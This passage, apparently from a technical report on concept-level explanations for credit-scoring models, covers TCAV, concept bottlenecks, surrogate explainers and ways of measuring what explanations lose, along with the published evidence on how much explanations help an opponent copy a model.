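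A lender could apply the same method to a credit network. It would first collect files that clearly illustrate the concept "overstretched borrower" and some random files. Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 pictures for a concept. The lender would then run both sets through the network and record the activations, which are the numbers that the units in one of its internal layers produce. It would train a simple linear classifier on these activations to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them. Moving a file's activations along this vector makes the network represent the file as more like an overstretched borrower.

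The last step is to measure how the network's output changes with a small move in that direction:

S(x) = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v

where f(x) stands for the activations for applicant x, hₖ is the part of the network that turns activations into a score for outcome k, such as refusal, and v is the concept's vector, scaled to length one. The gradient ∇hₖ gives the slope of the score in every direction, and multiplying it by v picks out the slope in the concept's direction. If S(x) is positive, a little more of the concept makes a refusal more likely. The share of refused applicants with a positive S(x) is the TCAV score for refusals.

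A random set of files also produces a vector, but a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random files, and reject the concept unless its TCAV scores consistently differ from 0.5.

The worked model has no internal layers, but its six inputs can stand in for one. Suppose the vector for "existing debt" points equally towards card utilisation and instalment loans. The slope of the approval score in that direction is (−0.8 − 0.3)/√2, or about −0.78, for every applicant, because the model is linear. The TCAV score for refusals is therefore 1, so existing debt appears to matter for every refusal, even that of someone with no debts. This is because the method measures how a little more debt would change the score, not how much a person's existing debt contributed to it. It can help a lender or an auditor check the model, but it's a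 poor basis for a refusal letter.

The examples also determine what the concept means. When Kim and colleagues used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest. If a lender's examples of overstretched borrowers were mostly young, its vector might partly represent youth.

All this requires access to the network's internals, which outsiders don't have. For confidential models, Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) propose measures that need only the model's decisions and a set of cases with labelled concepts, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*. One measure, which they associate with necessity, is the average presence of the concept among people with a given outcome. Another, which they associate with sufficiency, is the average outcome among people with the concept.

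Suppose a lender refuses 100 people, 80 of whom have high debts. If high debt counts as +1 and its absence as −1, the first measure is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6. If the lender accepts another 120 people with high debts, the second measure is (80 − 120)/200 = −0.2. So most people the lender refuses have high debts, but high debts usually aren't enough for a refusal.

Feng and colleagues show that a version of the TCAV score comes close to their measure of necessity under some simplifying assumptions. Their measure of sufficiency is related to completeness scores, which assess how well a set of concepts can account for a model's predictions.

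These simple measures can't distinguish a concept the model uses from one that is only correlated with a concept it uses. If renters tend to have high card utilisation, a model that relies on card utilisation will refuse many renters. Renting will then look important even though the model has no information about it. An outsider can use the measures to find patterns worth asking about, but not to establish why the model made a decision.

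### Making the model decide from concepts

A more drastic solution is to build a model that can't reach a decision except through concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe it as

prediction = f(g(x))

where g turns the inputs x into concept scores and f turns the concept scores into a prediction. The second part never sees the inputs. For a knee X-ray, g might detect bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and f would use these to grade the arthritis.

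The paper compares three ways to train such a model. In the independent version, f learns from the true concepts and g learns separately to predict them. In the sequential version, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, including the mistakes. In the joint version, both learn together, and a setting controls how much the accuracy of the concepts counts relative to the accuracy of the final prediction. Joint training lets the model adjust its concepts to improve that prediction.

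Koh and colleagues tested all three on knee X-rays, using ten concepts, and on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour.

| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

In the knee task, deciding from concepts did not hurt the model's performance and may have helped slightly. But radiologists use these concepts to grade arthritis, so the concepts already contained most of the information the model needed.

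The loss in performance can be much larger when the concepts cover less. In *DiConStruct*, Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024) trained a joint bottleneck model on payment data with six fraud concepts. It caught about 47 percent of fraud at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, compared with 63 percent for an ordinary neural network. A lender that reduced hundreds of features to three or four broad concepts could well see a similar loss.

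The advantage of a bottleneck is that anyone with access can edit a concept score and see how the prediction changes. Koh and colleagues point out that this test fails for a network that predicts concepts and decisions side by side, because changing a concept score doesn't affect the decision.

The model in the worked example is already a bottleneck, because its score is 1.0 plus the three concept totals. If the lender resets existing debt to the average, the score rises from −1.1 to −0.2, and the applicant still doesn't get the loan. If it resets any two of the three concepts, the score becomes positive and the applicant gets the loan.

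But resetting card utilisation alone raises the score to +0.1, which is enough for approval. Resetting the whole concept does less, because it also removes the points the applicant gained for having few loans. If the lender tells applicants like this one that average debts would not have been enough, they might give up, even though a lower card balance would have got them the loan.

Koh and colleagues also stress that these edits change the model's estimate of a concept, not the concept itself. For instance, a bottleneck model can predict arthritis from swelling even if the swelling doesn't cause the arthritis. The edits are also meaningful only if the scores match the concepts they are named after. One check is how accurate the scores are on new cases, but a fairly accurate score can still carry extra information that its name doesn't suggest.

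### Explaining one model with another

Moreira and colleagues, also at Feedzai, wanted to explain decisions with concepts without the loss of accuracy. They kept the original model unchanged to make the decisions, and trained a surrogate, DiConStruct, to imitate its scores and explain them.

The surrogate needs a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which concepts influence each other and which influence the fraud score. Experts can draw the graph, or an algorithm can infer it from data. For each transaction, one part of the surrogate estimates what is particular to each concept in that case. Another part follows the arrows, combining these estimates with the influence of the other concepts to compute a fraud score. To measure how much a concept mattered, the researchers set it to present or absent in the surrogate and see how much the score changes.

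The researchers used 5.5 million transactions and six concepts: good customer history, high-speed ordering, and suspicious delivery, device, email and items. Analysts labelled 2,643 transactions, and models trained on some of these supplied labels for the rest. They trained and tested the surrogate on the transactions the existing fraud system was least certain about, because people would most want those explained.

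Fidelity here is 100 percent minus the average gap between the surrogate's score and the original model's. In the global version of DiConStruct, each arrow has the same strength for every transaction, while in the local version the strengths vary by transaction.

| Original model | Fidelity of global version | Fidelity of local version |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 96–97% | 99% |
| LightGBM (a model made of many decision trees) | 92–93% | 99% |

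The 99 percent is less impressive than it looks because the local version receives the original model's score as an input. A surrogate given that score can reproduce it without having found the right reasons for it. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that this is why the local version does better. The global figures are more informative, but they also measure only whether the scores match.

Fidelity gives almost no reason to prefer one graph of the relations between concepts over another. The researchers tried three graphs from different algorithms and a trivial one in which no concept influenced any other. Although the graphs describe these relations differently, the global version's fidelity for the neural network was between 96.1 and 96.6 percent with all four.

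The surrogate also identified the concepts less reliably than its accuracy of roughly 82.5 percent suggests. Each concept was present in only about 18 percent of the hand-labelled transactions on average, so a program that always answered "absent" would have been right about 82 percent of the time. The scores still carried some information, since a similar network that predicted only the concepts ranked transactions clearly better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.78. But an analyst who read "suspicious device" as a definite finding would often be misled.

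A surrogate is the easiest of these methods for a lender to add to an existing model, and it reveals little because the applicant sees only concepts. But the letter gives the surrogate's reason, which may differ from the original model's. If the original model gives someone a low score because of pawn-shop spending, and the surrogate reaches a similar score through "payment record", the letter will give the wrong reason. The fidelity figure will still be high, because it measures only how closely the scores match.

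### Choosing how broad the concepts should be

With any of these methods, the lender has to decide how broad to make its concepts. It can look for narrower concepts where the features in a group affect the decision in opposite ways, as they do in existing debt. If the lender wrote "credit card balances" instead of "existing debt", the applicant would no longer be tempted to pay off an instalment loan, and competitors would learn only that the lender considers card use, which they could have guessed.

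Financial stability is harder to narrow, because doing so could expose the feature the lender wants to hide. As a compromise, the lender could split it into "housing history" and "spending patterns". The applicant's three largest reasons would then be credit card balances (−1.2), spending patterns (−0.9) and payment record (−0.7). This reveals that the lender looks at spending, which may be more than it wants to disclose, but not which purchases matter. The applicant at least learns that their spending counted against them and can ask about it.

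Explanations can be more abstract for some users than for others. *Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) presents a system that lets users ask for a more or less abstract answer. A user first asks a question, such as when a robot moves at high speed. The system searches for combinations of input ranges, called boxes, in which the model could behave that way. It then describes the boxes using a library of named conditions, such as "pole angle high".

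If the user wants a more abstract answer, the system uses larger boxes or merges small ones, and looks for conditions that cover them. This usually gives a shorter description in broader terms. For a less abstract answer, it uses smaller boxes. For some types of question, the user also gets a formal guarantee that the description covers every case in which the behaviour could occur, although it may include extra cases.

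Bayani and Mitsch tested Fanoos on a program that balances a double pendulum and on a model that predicts how heavily a computer's processor is used. In more than 130 simulated conversations, the answers generally changed in the direction requested. For the processor model, asking for more abstraction typically removed seven or eight alternatives from the description, and asking for less added seven. No real users took part, so the tests don't show whether people would find the answers more helpful.

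A lender couldn't let applicants use Fanoos without limits. When no named condition fits a box, Fanoos lists the exact ranges, which could reveal a credit model's thresholds. Even without the ranges, an applicant who kept asking for less abstract answers would eventually get to "pawn-shop spending". The lender would have to limit how specific the answers can get for each concept. For example, it could let applicants go from "existing debt" down to "credit card balances", but from "financial stability" only as far as "spending patterns".

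## Measuring how much a concept-level explanation loses

A lender always loses information when it replaces six contributions with two or three broad reasons, and the measured loss depends on the measure it uses. Checking only whether the reasons in a letter are true can miss a large factor that was left out, and checking only whether a surrogate matches the model's decisions can miss that its reasons are wrong.

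| Measure | Question | When to use it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How closely do the explanation's predictions match the model's? | When a surrogate supplies the reasons | Wrong reasons behind the right scores |
| Completeness | How well could someone predict the decision from the concepts alone? | When choosing a set of concepts | Features that cancel out inside a concept |
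| Order of reasons | Do the largest factors still come first? | When the letter gives only a few reasons | Concept scores that don't match their names |
| Correctness | Did the thing named in the letter really affect the decision? | For every letter to a person | Factors the letter leaves out |

### Agreement and completeness

Agreement is the easiest measure to calculate. The lender runs the surrogate and the model on the same applicants and counts how often their decisions match, or averages the gap between their scores. But a high figure means little when most decisions go the same way. If the six features in the worked model are independent and normally distributed, the model approves about 72 percent of applicants. A surrogate that approved everyone would agree with it about 72 percent of the time and get every refusal wrong. Since people mostly want refusals explained, the lender should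 report agreement on refusals separately.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for whether a set of concepts is enough to account for a network's predictions. They train a small network to turn the concept scores back into the original network's internal activations, then let the rest of the original network finish the prediction. The completeness score is the share of the accuracy that survives:

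η = (A_concepts − A_guess) / (A_model − A_guess)

where A_concepts is the best accuracy achievable from the concept scores alone, A_model is the accuracy of the full model, and A_guess is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 1 means that the concepts lose nothing, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing.

Yeh and colleagues measure accuracy against the true answers, which for a loan would be whether the person repaid. Feng and colleagues point out that repayment has no bearing on what influenced the model's decision, so they use the model's own decisions as the right answers, which makes A_model equal to 1.

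The three concept totals in the worked model have a completeness of 1 because they add up to the model's score. Suppose the lender drops financial stability and keeps the totals for existing debt and payment record. Under the same assumptions about the features, the best prediction from those two totals matches the model for 84 percent of applicants, but for only 64 percent of the refusals. Completeness relative to random guessing is then (0.84 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.68. Completeness relative to approving everyone is (0.84 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.43. The lower figure is fairer because approving everyone matches the model for 72 percent of applicants without using any concepts. An applicant who reads the letter has even less information, because the letter doesn't include the totals.

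Leaving out a single concept can greatly reduce completeness when the model combines concepts in a complicated way. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "yes" whenever an odd number of concepts is present. If each concept is as likely to be present as absent, someone who knows all but one of them can only guess the answer at random, so completeness drops from 1 to 0. Yeh and colleagues therefore use Shapley values to measure how much each concept adds to the completeness score.

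A high completeness score doesn't guarantee a good explanation. In a test on film reviews, four concepts the method discovered had a completeness of 0.97. Two consisted mostly of negative phrases, with frequent words like "worst" and "awful", and the other two leaned positive. Such concepts come close to restating the model's judgment that a review is negative instead of explaining it. Similarly, a lender could get a perfect completeness score with a single concept called "creditworthiness" that repeats the model's output.

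### What cancels out inside a concept

The three concepts in the worked model are complete, but they still hide a lot. The lender can measure how much by comparing the size of the contributions, ignoring their signs, before and after grouping.

| Concept | Size of its contributions | Size of its total | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Payment record | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
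| Financial stability | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All three | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

So 1.4 of the original 3.5, or 40 percent, cancels out inside the groups. In general,

cancellation = 1 − (sum of the sizes of the concept totals) / (sum of the sizes of the contributions)

Some cancellation is reasonable, since someone with high card balances and few loans arguably has only moderately high debts. Canceling makes much less sense for financial stability, because living at the same address for years has little to do with shopping at pawn shops.

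The percentage is also hard to interpret for a single applicant. This applicant's contributions add up to −2.1, so any grouping leaves at least 2.1, and at most 40 percent can cancel. Putting every feature into a single concept called "your finances" would also give 40 percent. If all of an applicant's features counted against them, nothing would cancel under any grouping. The lender should therefore calculate the percentage for many refused applicants and look at how much it varies, and especially at the concepts where the most cancels.

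Cancellation matters most when it changes the order of the reasons. Here, months at address offsets enough of the harm from pawn-shop spending to put financial stability last. One way to measure this is to take each pair of harmful features from different concepts and check whether the concepts are in the same order as the features. Three of the five such pairs are in the right order, because card utilisation correctly outranks the other three harmful features. The other two are not, because pawn-shop spending wrongly ranks below both payment features.

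A lender that gives only two reasons can also calculate what share of the harmful contributions those reasons cover. The four harmful contributions add up to −2.8. Existing debt and payment record account for −1.9 of that, or 68 percent. The remaining 32 percent comes from pawn-shop spending.

### Choosing the message by choosing the groups

There are 90 ways to sort six features into three groups. Most would be hard to defend, but several seem sensible and produce quite different letters. Here are two alternatives to the original grouping.

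| Grouping | Concept totals, most harmful first | The two reasons in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Existing debt −0.9; payment record −0.7; financial stability −0.5 | Existing debt, payment record |
| Missed payments with pawn-shop spending; card utilisation with loans; the two features measured in months | Financial pressure −1.3; borrowing −0.9; length of record +0.1 | Financial pressure, borrowing |
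| Card utilisation alone; months at address with pawn-shop spending; loans with both payment features | Credit card use −1.2; financial stability −0.5; loans and repayments −0.4 | Credit card use, financial stability |

All three letters explain the same refusal with the same arithmetic. The first would make the applicant worry about debts and late payments, and the second suggests that they looked short of cash. The third is the most useful for deciding which debt to pay off. Whoever chooses the groups can therefore choose the message the applicant gets, even if every total is correct.

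The lender can't produce just any explanation it wants, though. If the two payment features stay together as their own concept, no grouping of the other four features makes payment record the main reason. An auditor could use this kind of calculation to find which reasons hold under any sensible grouping and which depend on how the lender chose to group the features.

### Checking that the stated reason is true

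Each total above roughly measures the concept it is named after, because the lender decided which features belong to that concept. When a model learns its concepts from examples, as Balayan and colleagues' fraud network did, someone needs to check that the model's output for each concept also matches the name.

A model's final predictions can be accurate even when its concept scores are wrong. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed this with pictures of simple objects such as a red striped square. They taught a model its concepts from visually different pictures, such as abstract patterns, then trained a classifier that identified every object correctly from the resulting concept scores. When they replaced this classifier with the correct rule for identifying objects from their true colour, shape and texture, accuracy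 fell to 21 percent, because the concept scores were often wrong and the trained classifier had learned to compensate for the errors.

When an automatic object detector supplied the concept labels, the trained classifier was again nearly perfect, but the correct rule got only 4 percent right, against about 3 percent for guessing. Random mistakes did much less harm. The correct rule still reached 98 percent when a quarter of the true labels were randomly flipped, because the errors averaged out during training. For a lender, occasional clerical errors may therefore be a smaller problem than an old rule that always mislabels a certain kind of customer.

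Schmalwasser and colleagues also offer a warning sign that needs no concept labels for the new cases. They train a simple classifier to distinguish the data used to teach the concepts from the data the model will be used on. The more easily the classifier separates the two, the worse the concepts tend to transfer. In their tests, this ease of separation had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual errors. A lender that learned the concept "overstretched borrower" from credit card customers could run this check before applying the concept to mortgages.

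A concept score can be accurate even if the concept made no difference to the decision. To find out whether it did, the lender has to change the concept and run the model again. This applicant would still have been refused with average debts and everything else unchanged, so a letter can correctly say that existing debt "counted against" them, but it is doubtful whether it can call debt "the reason for refusal".

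### The accuracy cost of deciding from concepts

Adding up contributions doesn't make the model less accurate, because it doesn't change the model. An organisation loses accuracy when it builds a concept bottleneck, a model that can use only the concepts to decide. Recent results suggest that this loss can be small when the model has many concepts and good tools for recognising them.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compared bottlenecks with unrestricted classifiers that used the same image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers.

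| Task | Bottleneck | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 types of object, older encoder | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| 100 types of object, stronger encoder | 96.1% | 96.6% |
| Types of place, older encoder | 35.4% | 47.3% |

The gap for objects shrank from about six points to half a point. This wasn't only due to the encoder, since the second result also used a different model to score the concepts. Training the bottleneck to imitate the unrestricted classifier also added about three points for objects with the older encoder.

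By October 2026, the gap had almost disappeared in some tests. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large pool of unnamed patterns that a program found inside a network. It then repeatedly adds to the bottleneck whichever pattern best explains where it still disagrees with an unrestricted "teacher" model. Across six image datasets, the final bottlenecks were on average 0.4 percentage points less accurate than their teachers.

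But these bottlenecks used an average of 145 patterns, which were named only afterwards. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names, and warn that the bottleneck will reproduce any misleading shortcut the teacher relies on. A lender that wants three or four familiar concepts will probably lose more accuracy than these bottlenecks did.

A small gap can also mean that the concepts aren't doing anything. Tapli and colleagues found that some popular bottlenecks exceeded 85 percent on the object task with random strings of letters as their "concepts", or with terms from Roman law. These models calculate each concept as a weighted sum of all the inputs, and then calculate the answer as a weighted sum of the concepts. With enough concepts, the two steps together can do the same as a single weighted sum of the inputs:

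W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x = Wx

where x stands for the inputs and W₁, W₂ and W for tables of weights. The model can therefore ignore what the concepts mean. When Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step before the concepts, random words cost the model about 25 points. The worked credit model is linear too, but its concepts are not interchangeable in this way, because each one can use only its own two features.

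### Concept scores that carry extra information

A bottleneck can also keep its accuracy because its concept scores carry information beyond the concepts themselves. Researchers call this "information leakage", but "extra information" is a clearer name here because it avoids confusion with leakage to an outsider.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested this with handwritten digits. Their model had to classify each digit as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all the fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were always absent and should have been useless. The model's accuracy should have been 50 percent, but it was 69 percent.

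It could do this because the concept scores were probabilities. A digit that looks a little like a four gets a slightly higher score than one that looks nothing like it, and these small differences carry some information about which digit it is. Nobody had trained the concept scores to help with the task, but the second part of the model learned to use them.

One remedy is to round each score to yes or no. In the experiments of *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), this brought accuracy back to about 50 percent on data where the concepts were uninformative by design. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even yes-or-no concepts can carry extra information if there are enough of them. Rounding also removes legitimate detail. In *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021), Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues note that two cases with different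 scores can get identical explanations, and suggest splitting a concept into finer ones when this happens. In the worked model, debt totals of −0.9 and −0.1 would both become "existing debt counted against you".

Ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal the problem. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compares two models on an artificial table of data. Both got about 99 percent of the concepts and 99 percent of the final answers right. When the researchers replaced the concept scores with the correct values, one model did as well as it should have, but the other fell 30 points short because it had come to depend on something in the scores besides the concepts.

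They measure the extra information in a concept as

extra information = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

where c is the true concept, ĉ the model's score for it and y the outcome. I is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the outcome. The result is above zero if the score says more about the outcome than the true concept does. A second formula does the same for what one concept score reveals about another.

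Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, applied a similar idea to the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. The best classifier could identify only about 37 percent of the birds from the concepts people had marked in each photograph, while widely used bottleneck models have reported accuracies above 70 percent. Much of the models' accuracy must therefore come from somewhere other than the labelled concepts. That source may be legitimate, since only one person labelled each photograph and a model may detect details that the labels leave out.

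Concept-level explanations lose information partly because some models don't decide from the scores they display. A concept embedding model represents each concept with a long list of numbers but shows the user a single score. When Saralajew and colleagues trained one on the labels for individual photographs, it identified 67.5 percent of the birds. A simple classifier given only the displayed scores identified 52.2 percent. In another test, they blurred the part of the bird that a concept described. The concept's displayed score, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 on average, but the predicted species changed in 19 percent of cases.

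The displayed scores can also be based on the wrong evidence. When the researchers computed each concept's score from only small patches of the picture, the accuracy recoverable from the scores fell from 72 to 43 percent, close to the accuracy possible with the true concepts. Even then, models trained on one set of labels per species often based their scores for wings and tails on the head.

Extra information in a concept score harms both fidelity and secrecy. Suppose a lender trains a model to score existing debt, but the score also falls by 0.2 for each standard deviation of pawn-shop spending. Our applicant's debt score would be −1.1 instead of −0.9, and the letter would attribute the difference to their debts when it came from their pawn-shop spending. If the letter included the score, two applicants with identical cards and loans could compare theirs and discover that the lender was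 using something else. Leaving the score out would protect the secret, but the explanation would still be wrong. It is safer to calculate each concept's score only from that concept's own features.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that extra information isn't necessarily bad, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model that uses only those concepts will be inaccurate. With only 22 concepts for the bird photographs, a strict bottleneck was right 47.6 percent of the time. A model with the same concepts and 500 additional unnamed numbers reached 73.3 percent. Its concept scores were about as accurate as the bottleneck's, and it gave the most weight to nearly the same concepts for each species. It also responded well when researchers corrected its concept values, because its training had rewarded right answers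 after such corrections.

This argument is good for someone like a radiologist, who can look at the X-ray and treat the concepts as a partial explanation. It is weaker for an applicant who sees only the letter and will probably assume that it gives the main reasons. Reducing the extra information also doesn't always hurt accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), a training penalty meant to reduce this information improved accuracy on the bird photographs. The trade-off is probably worst when the concepts are few and broad, which is what a lender who wants to keep its model secret would prefer.

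### Feature attributions are approximations too

One could defend concept-level explanations by pointing out that all these losses are measured against a list of feature contributions, which is itself an approximation. Feng and colleagues note that different attribution methods give different and sometimes inconsistent results for the same model.

The reply has some force even in the worked model, because the contributions depend on the comparison group. If the lender keeps its model and feature groups but compares against people whose pawn-shop spending is −0.5 instead of 0, financial stability totals −0.95 and moves from last place to first, ahead of existing debt at −0.9. Cancellation falls from 40 to 35 percent.

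So a concept-level explanation shouldn't have to match one list of contributions perfectly. If two reasons are nearly equal and swap places when the comparison group changes, their order matters little. But pawn-shop spending is one of the two largest factors under both comparisons, so a letter that never mentions it loses important information.

### Reporting the loss

A lender could test its explanations on a few hundred past refusals and record the results as follows.

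1. Say which attribution method and comparison group the figures use, and whether the method treats the features as independent.
2. For each concept, give the typical cancellation and the worst cases.
3. Count how often the letter leaves out one of the two largest harmful features, and name the features it leaves out most.
4. Repeat the calculation with at least two other sensible groupings and another comparison group, and report how often the main reason changes.
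5. If a model learned the concepts, compare its scores with fresh human labels, one concept at a time. Then put in the correct values and see whether the final predictions get worse.
6. If a surrogate or bottleneck supplies the reasons, report its agreement with the original model on refusals, next to the result for meaningless concepts.

The full record would reveal the pawn-shop feature, so the lender would have to show it only to internal reviewers and auditors. The lender could publish the percentages without naming the features.

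## Measuring how much an explanation gives away

An opponent who copies a model after reading its explanations might have managed it without them. To find out what the explanations contributed, Oksuz and colleagues compare the opponent's success with and without them:

leakage = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

A is the attack, o is what the lender reveals anyway (the decision, or perhaps the approval probability), e is the explanation, K is what the opponent already knows, and Q is the number of applications they can submit. M is any measure of success where higher is better, such as the share of decisions that a copy of the model gets right. Everything except e has to stay the same.

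Few published attacks allow such a clean comparison, because researchers often add explanations and improve the attack at the same time. Liu and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, got strong results using explanations to work out whose records were in a model's training data. But they also chose queries in a new way, which beat older attacks by a wide margin even without explanations.

### Counting answers in the worked model

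Suppose an opponent knows that the score in the worked model is a weighted sum, knows which features each concept covers, and can submit applications with any standardised values. They have to find seven numbers, the six weights and the intercept.

If the lender returns the exact approval probability p, the opponent can convert it to a score with the formula ln(p / (1 − p)). An applicant who is average on every feature gets a score of 1.0, which is the intercept. The opponent then raises one feature at a time by one standard deviation and records how much the score changes, for a total of seven answers. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the general rule that recovering a logistic model with d features takes d + 1 answers. The attack comes from *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), which points out that most online prediction services reveal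 such probabilities.

One answer that gives all six exact contributions is enough to find all six weights, by dividing each contribution by its input value. If the answers give only the three exact concept totals, two answers are enough. In the worked model, the applicant's existing debt total gives the equation 1.5a − b = −0.9, where a is the weight for card utilisation and b the weight for instalment loans. A second applicant who is one standard deviation above average on both has a total of −1.1, so a + b = −1.1. Adding the two equations gives 2.5a = −2.0, so a is −0.8 and b is −0.3. The same two answers can also reveal the other four weights.

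This table shows how many of the seven numbers a careful opponent can find.

| What the lender returns | After 1 answer | After 2 answers | After 7 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Exact probability and three concept totals | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Exact probability and six contributions | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The concept totals leak three numbers after one answer, five after two, and none after seven (the second row minus the first). A lender that lets people look up exact probabilities as often as they like protects almost nothing by keeping its letters vague. If it reveals only decisions, the opponent starts with much less information, and exact totals would leak far more.

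Rounding the probability doesn't help much. If the lender reports 25 percent, the opponent still knows that the score lies between −1.13 and −1.07, and a few extra applications will average out most of the error.

Leaving out the numbers altogether helps more. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* provides some indirect support, noting that numerical concept scores preserve part of the structure of the original inputs.

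### How much a bare ranking reveals

The lender's letter in the worked model contains no numbers, but it names two of the three concepts in order of importance, which also settles which comes third. Three concepts can be ordered in six ways, so the ranking carries at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the letter named the two reasons in no particular order, it would carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

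A decision alone reveals at most one bit. If the lender explains only its refusals, an opponent can get seven different answers: an approval, or a refusal with one of the six orders. Each application then reveals at most 2.8 bits.

To copy the decisions, the opponent needs the ratio of each weight to the intercept, but not the absolute sizes, because doubling all the weights and the intercept changes no decisions. Suppose they want each ratio to the nearest 0.1 and know that it lies between −2 and 2. Each ratio then has 41 possible values, so the six have about 4.8 billion possible combinations. Picking out the right one takes just over 32 bits, so the opponent needs at least 33 answers if they see only decisions, or at least 12 if they also see the rankings.

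A ranking isn't automatically harmless. For example, if the opponent lowers the applicant's card utilisation from 1.5 to just below 1.25, existing debt and payment record swap places in the ranking, because both total −0.7 at 1.25. The application still fails, so an opponent who saw only decisions would have learned much less from this test. A real attack would need more answers whether the opponent saw rankings or only decisions, so this doesn't prove that rankings save an opponent much work.

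### A feature the opponent doesn't know about

These calculations assume that the opponent knows all six features. If they have never thought of pawn-shop spending, they can't solve for its weight, and their equations become inconsistent because two applicants who look identical on the other five features can get different scores.

The opponent can partly get around this by repeatedly altering one person's application, so that pawn-shop spending stays the same. If they use the applicant in the worked model, they will find the right weights for the other five features but an intercept of 0.1 instead of 1.0, because the intercept will include the −0.9 from pawn-shop spending.

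If the features are independent and normally distributed, a copy that uses only the other five features would match about 85 percent of the lender's decisions and 68 percent of its refusals, even with the right intercept. Approving everyone would match 72 percent of decisions. So an opponent can get only a moderately good copy without the secret feature.

Exact concept totals can reveal that a hidden feature exists. An opponent who thinks financial stability depends only on time at address will expect a total of zero for someone whose time at their address is average. A total of −0.9 shows that the concept includes something else. A ranking without totals can give a weaker hint. If a letter lists financial stability as the main problem for someone who has lived in the same house for twenty years, that person has reason to suspect a hidden feature, as does a competitor who reads the letter.

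### Copying models from gradients and counterfactuals

More complicated models take more queries to copy, but experiments show that detailed explanations can greatly reduce the number. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, tested gradients, which measure how steeply a model's output changes with each input. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then trained some copies to reproduce only the networks' outputs and others to reproduce both the outputs and the gradients.

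A copy of a small convolutional network, a common design for images, reached 95 percent accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. On a harder set of images, copying the same kind of network took 100 queries with gradients instead of 10,000. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. The model most like the credit model in the worked example had a single layer and 784 inputs. An opponent could copy it from one gradient and one prediction, instead of 784 predictions.

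Milli and colleagues also proved that, for a certain kind of network with one hidden layer, the number of gradient queries the opponent needs doesn't depend on the number of inputs. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and the gradient is the same throughout each region. The opponent moves along a line until the gradient changes. The difference between the old and new gradients gives the weights of one hidden unit, apart from their sign, which the opponent works out in a later step.

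A lender might well include a counterfactual in a letter, though it would not include a gradient. In the worked model, an exact counterfactual that changes only card utilisation gives the opponent one point on the boundary between approval and refusal. Six such points from sufficiently different applicants let the opponent copy every decision. If the lender instead described the nearest approved applicant and let all six features change, one answer would be enough. The shortest route to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the changes reveal the ratios between the weights.

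Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, tested this kind of attack on small neural networks that predicted income from census data, reoffending in Florida, and default among Taiwanese credit card users. The opponent submitted records, received a decision and one counterfactual for each, and trained a copy of the network on both. The table shows how often the copies agreed with the originals.

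| Task | 100 queries with counterfactuals | 1,000 queries with counterfactuals | Decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 89% | 94–95% | 81% (8,059 queries) |
| Reoffending | 87–89% | 92–94% | 71–85% (1,192 queries) |
| Card default | 97% | 98–99% | 89% (4,948 queries) |

The opponent without counterfactuals did worse despite having many more queries, so counterfactuals clearly leaked information about these models. Aïvodji and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to balanced training data. Every record comes with a counterfactual that has the opposite outcome, so the copy is trained on plenty of both outcomes even if the model rejects few people. Giving several different counterfactuals for each record improved the copies further.

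The opponent doesn't need realistic data either. When the researchers generated random records for the income task, agreement after 1,000 queries fell to about 84–86 percent, but was still higher than the 81 percent from decisions on thousands of real records.

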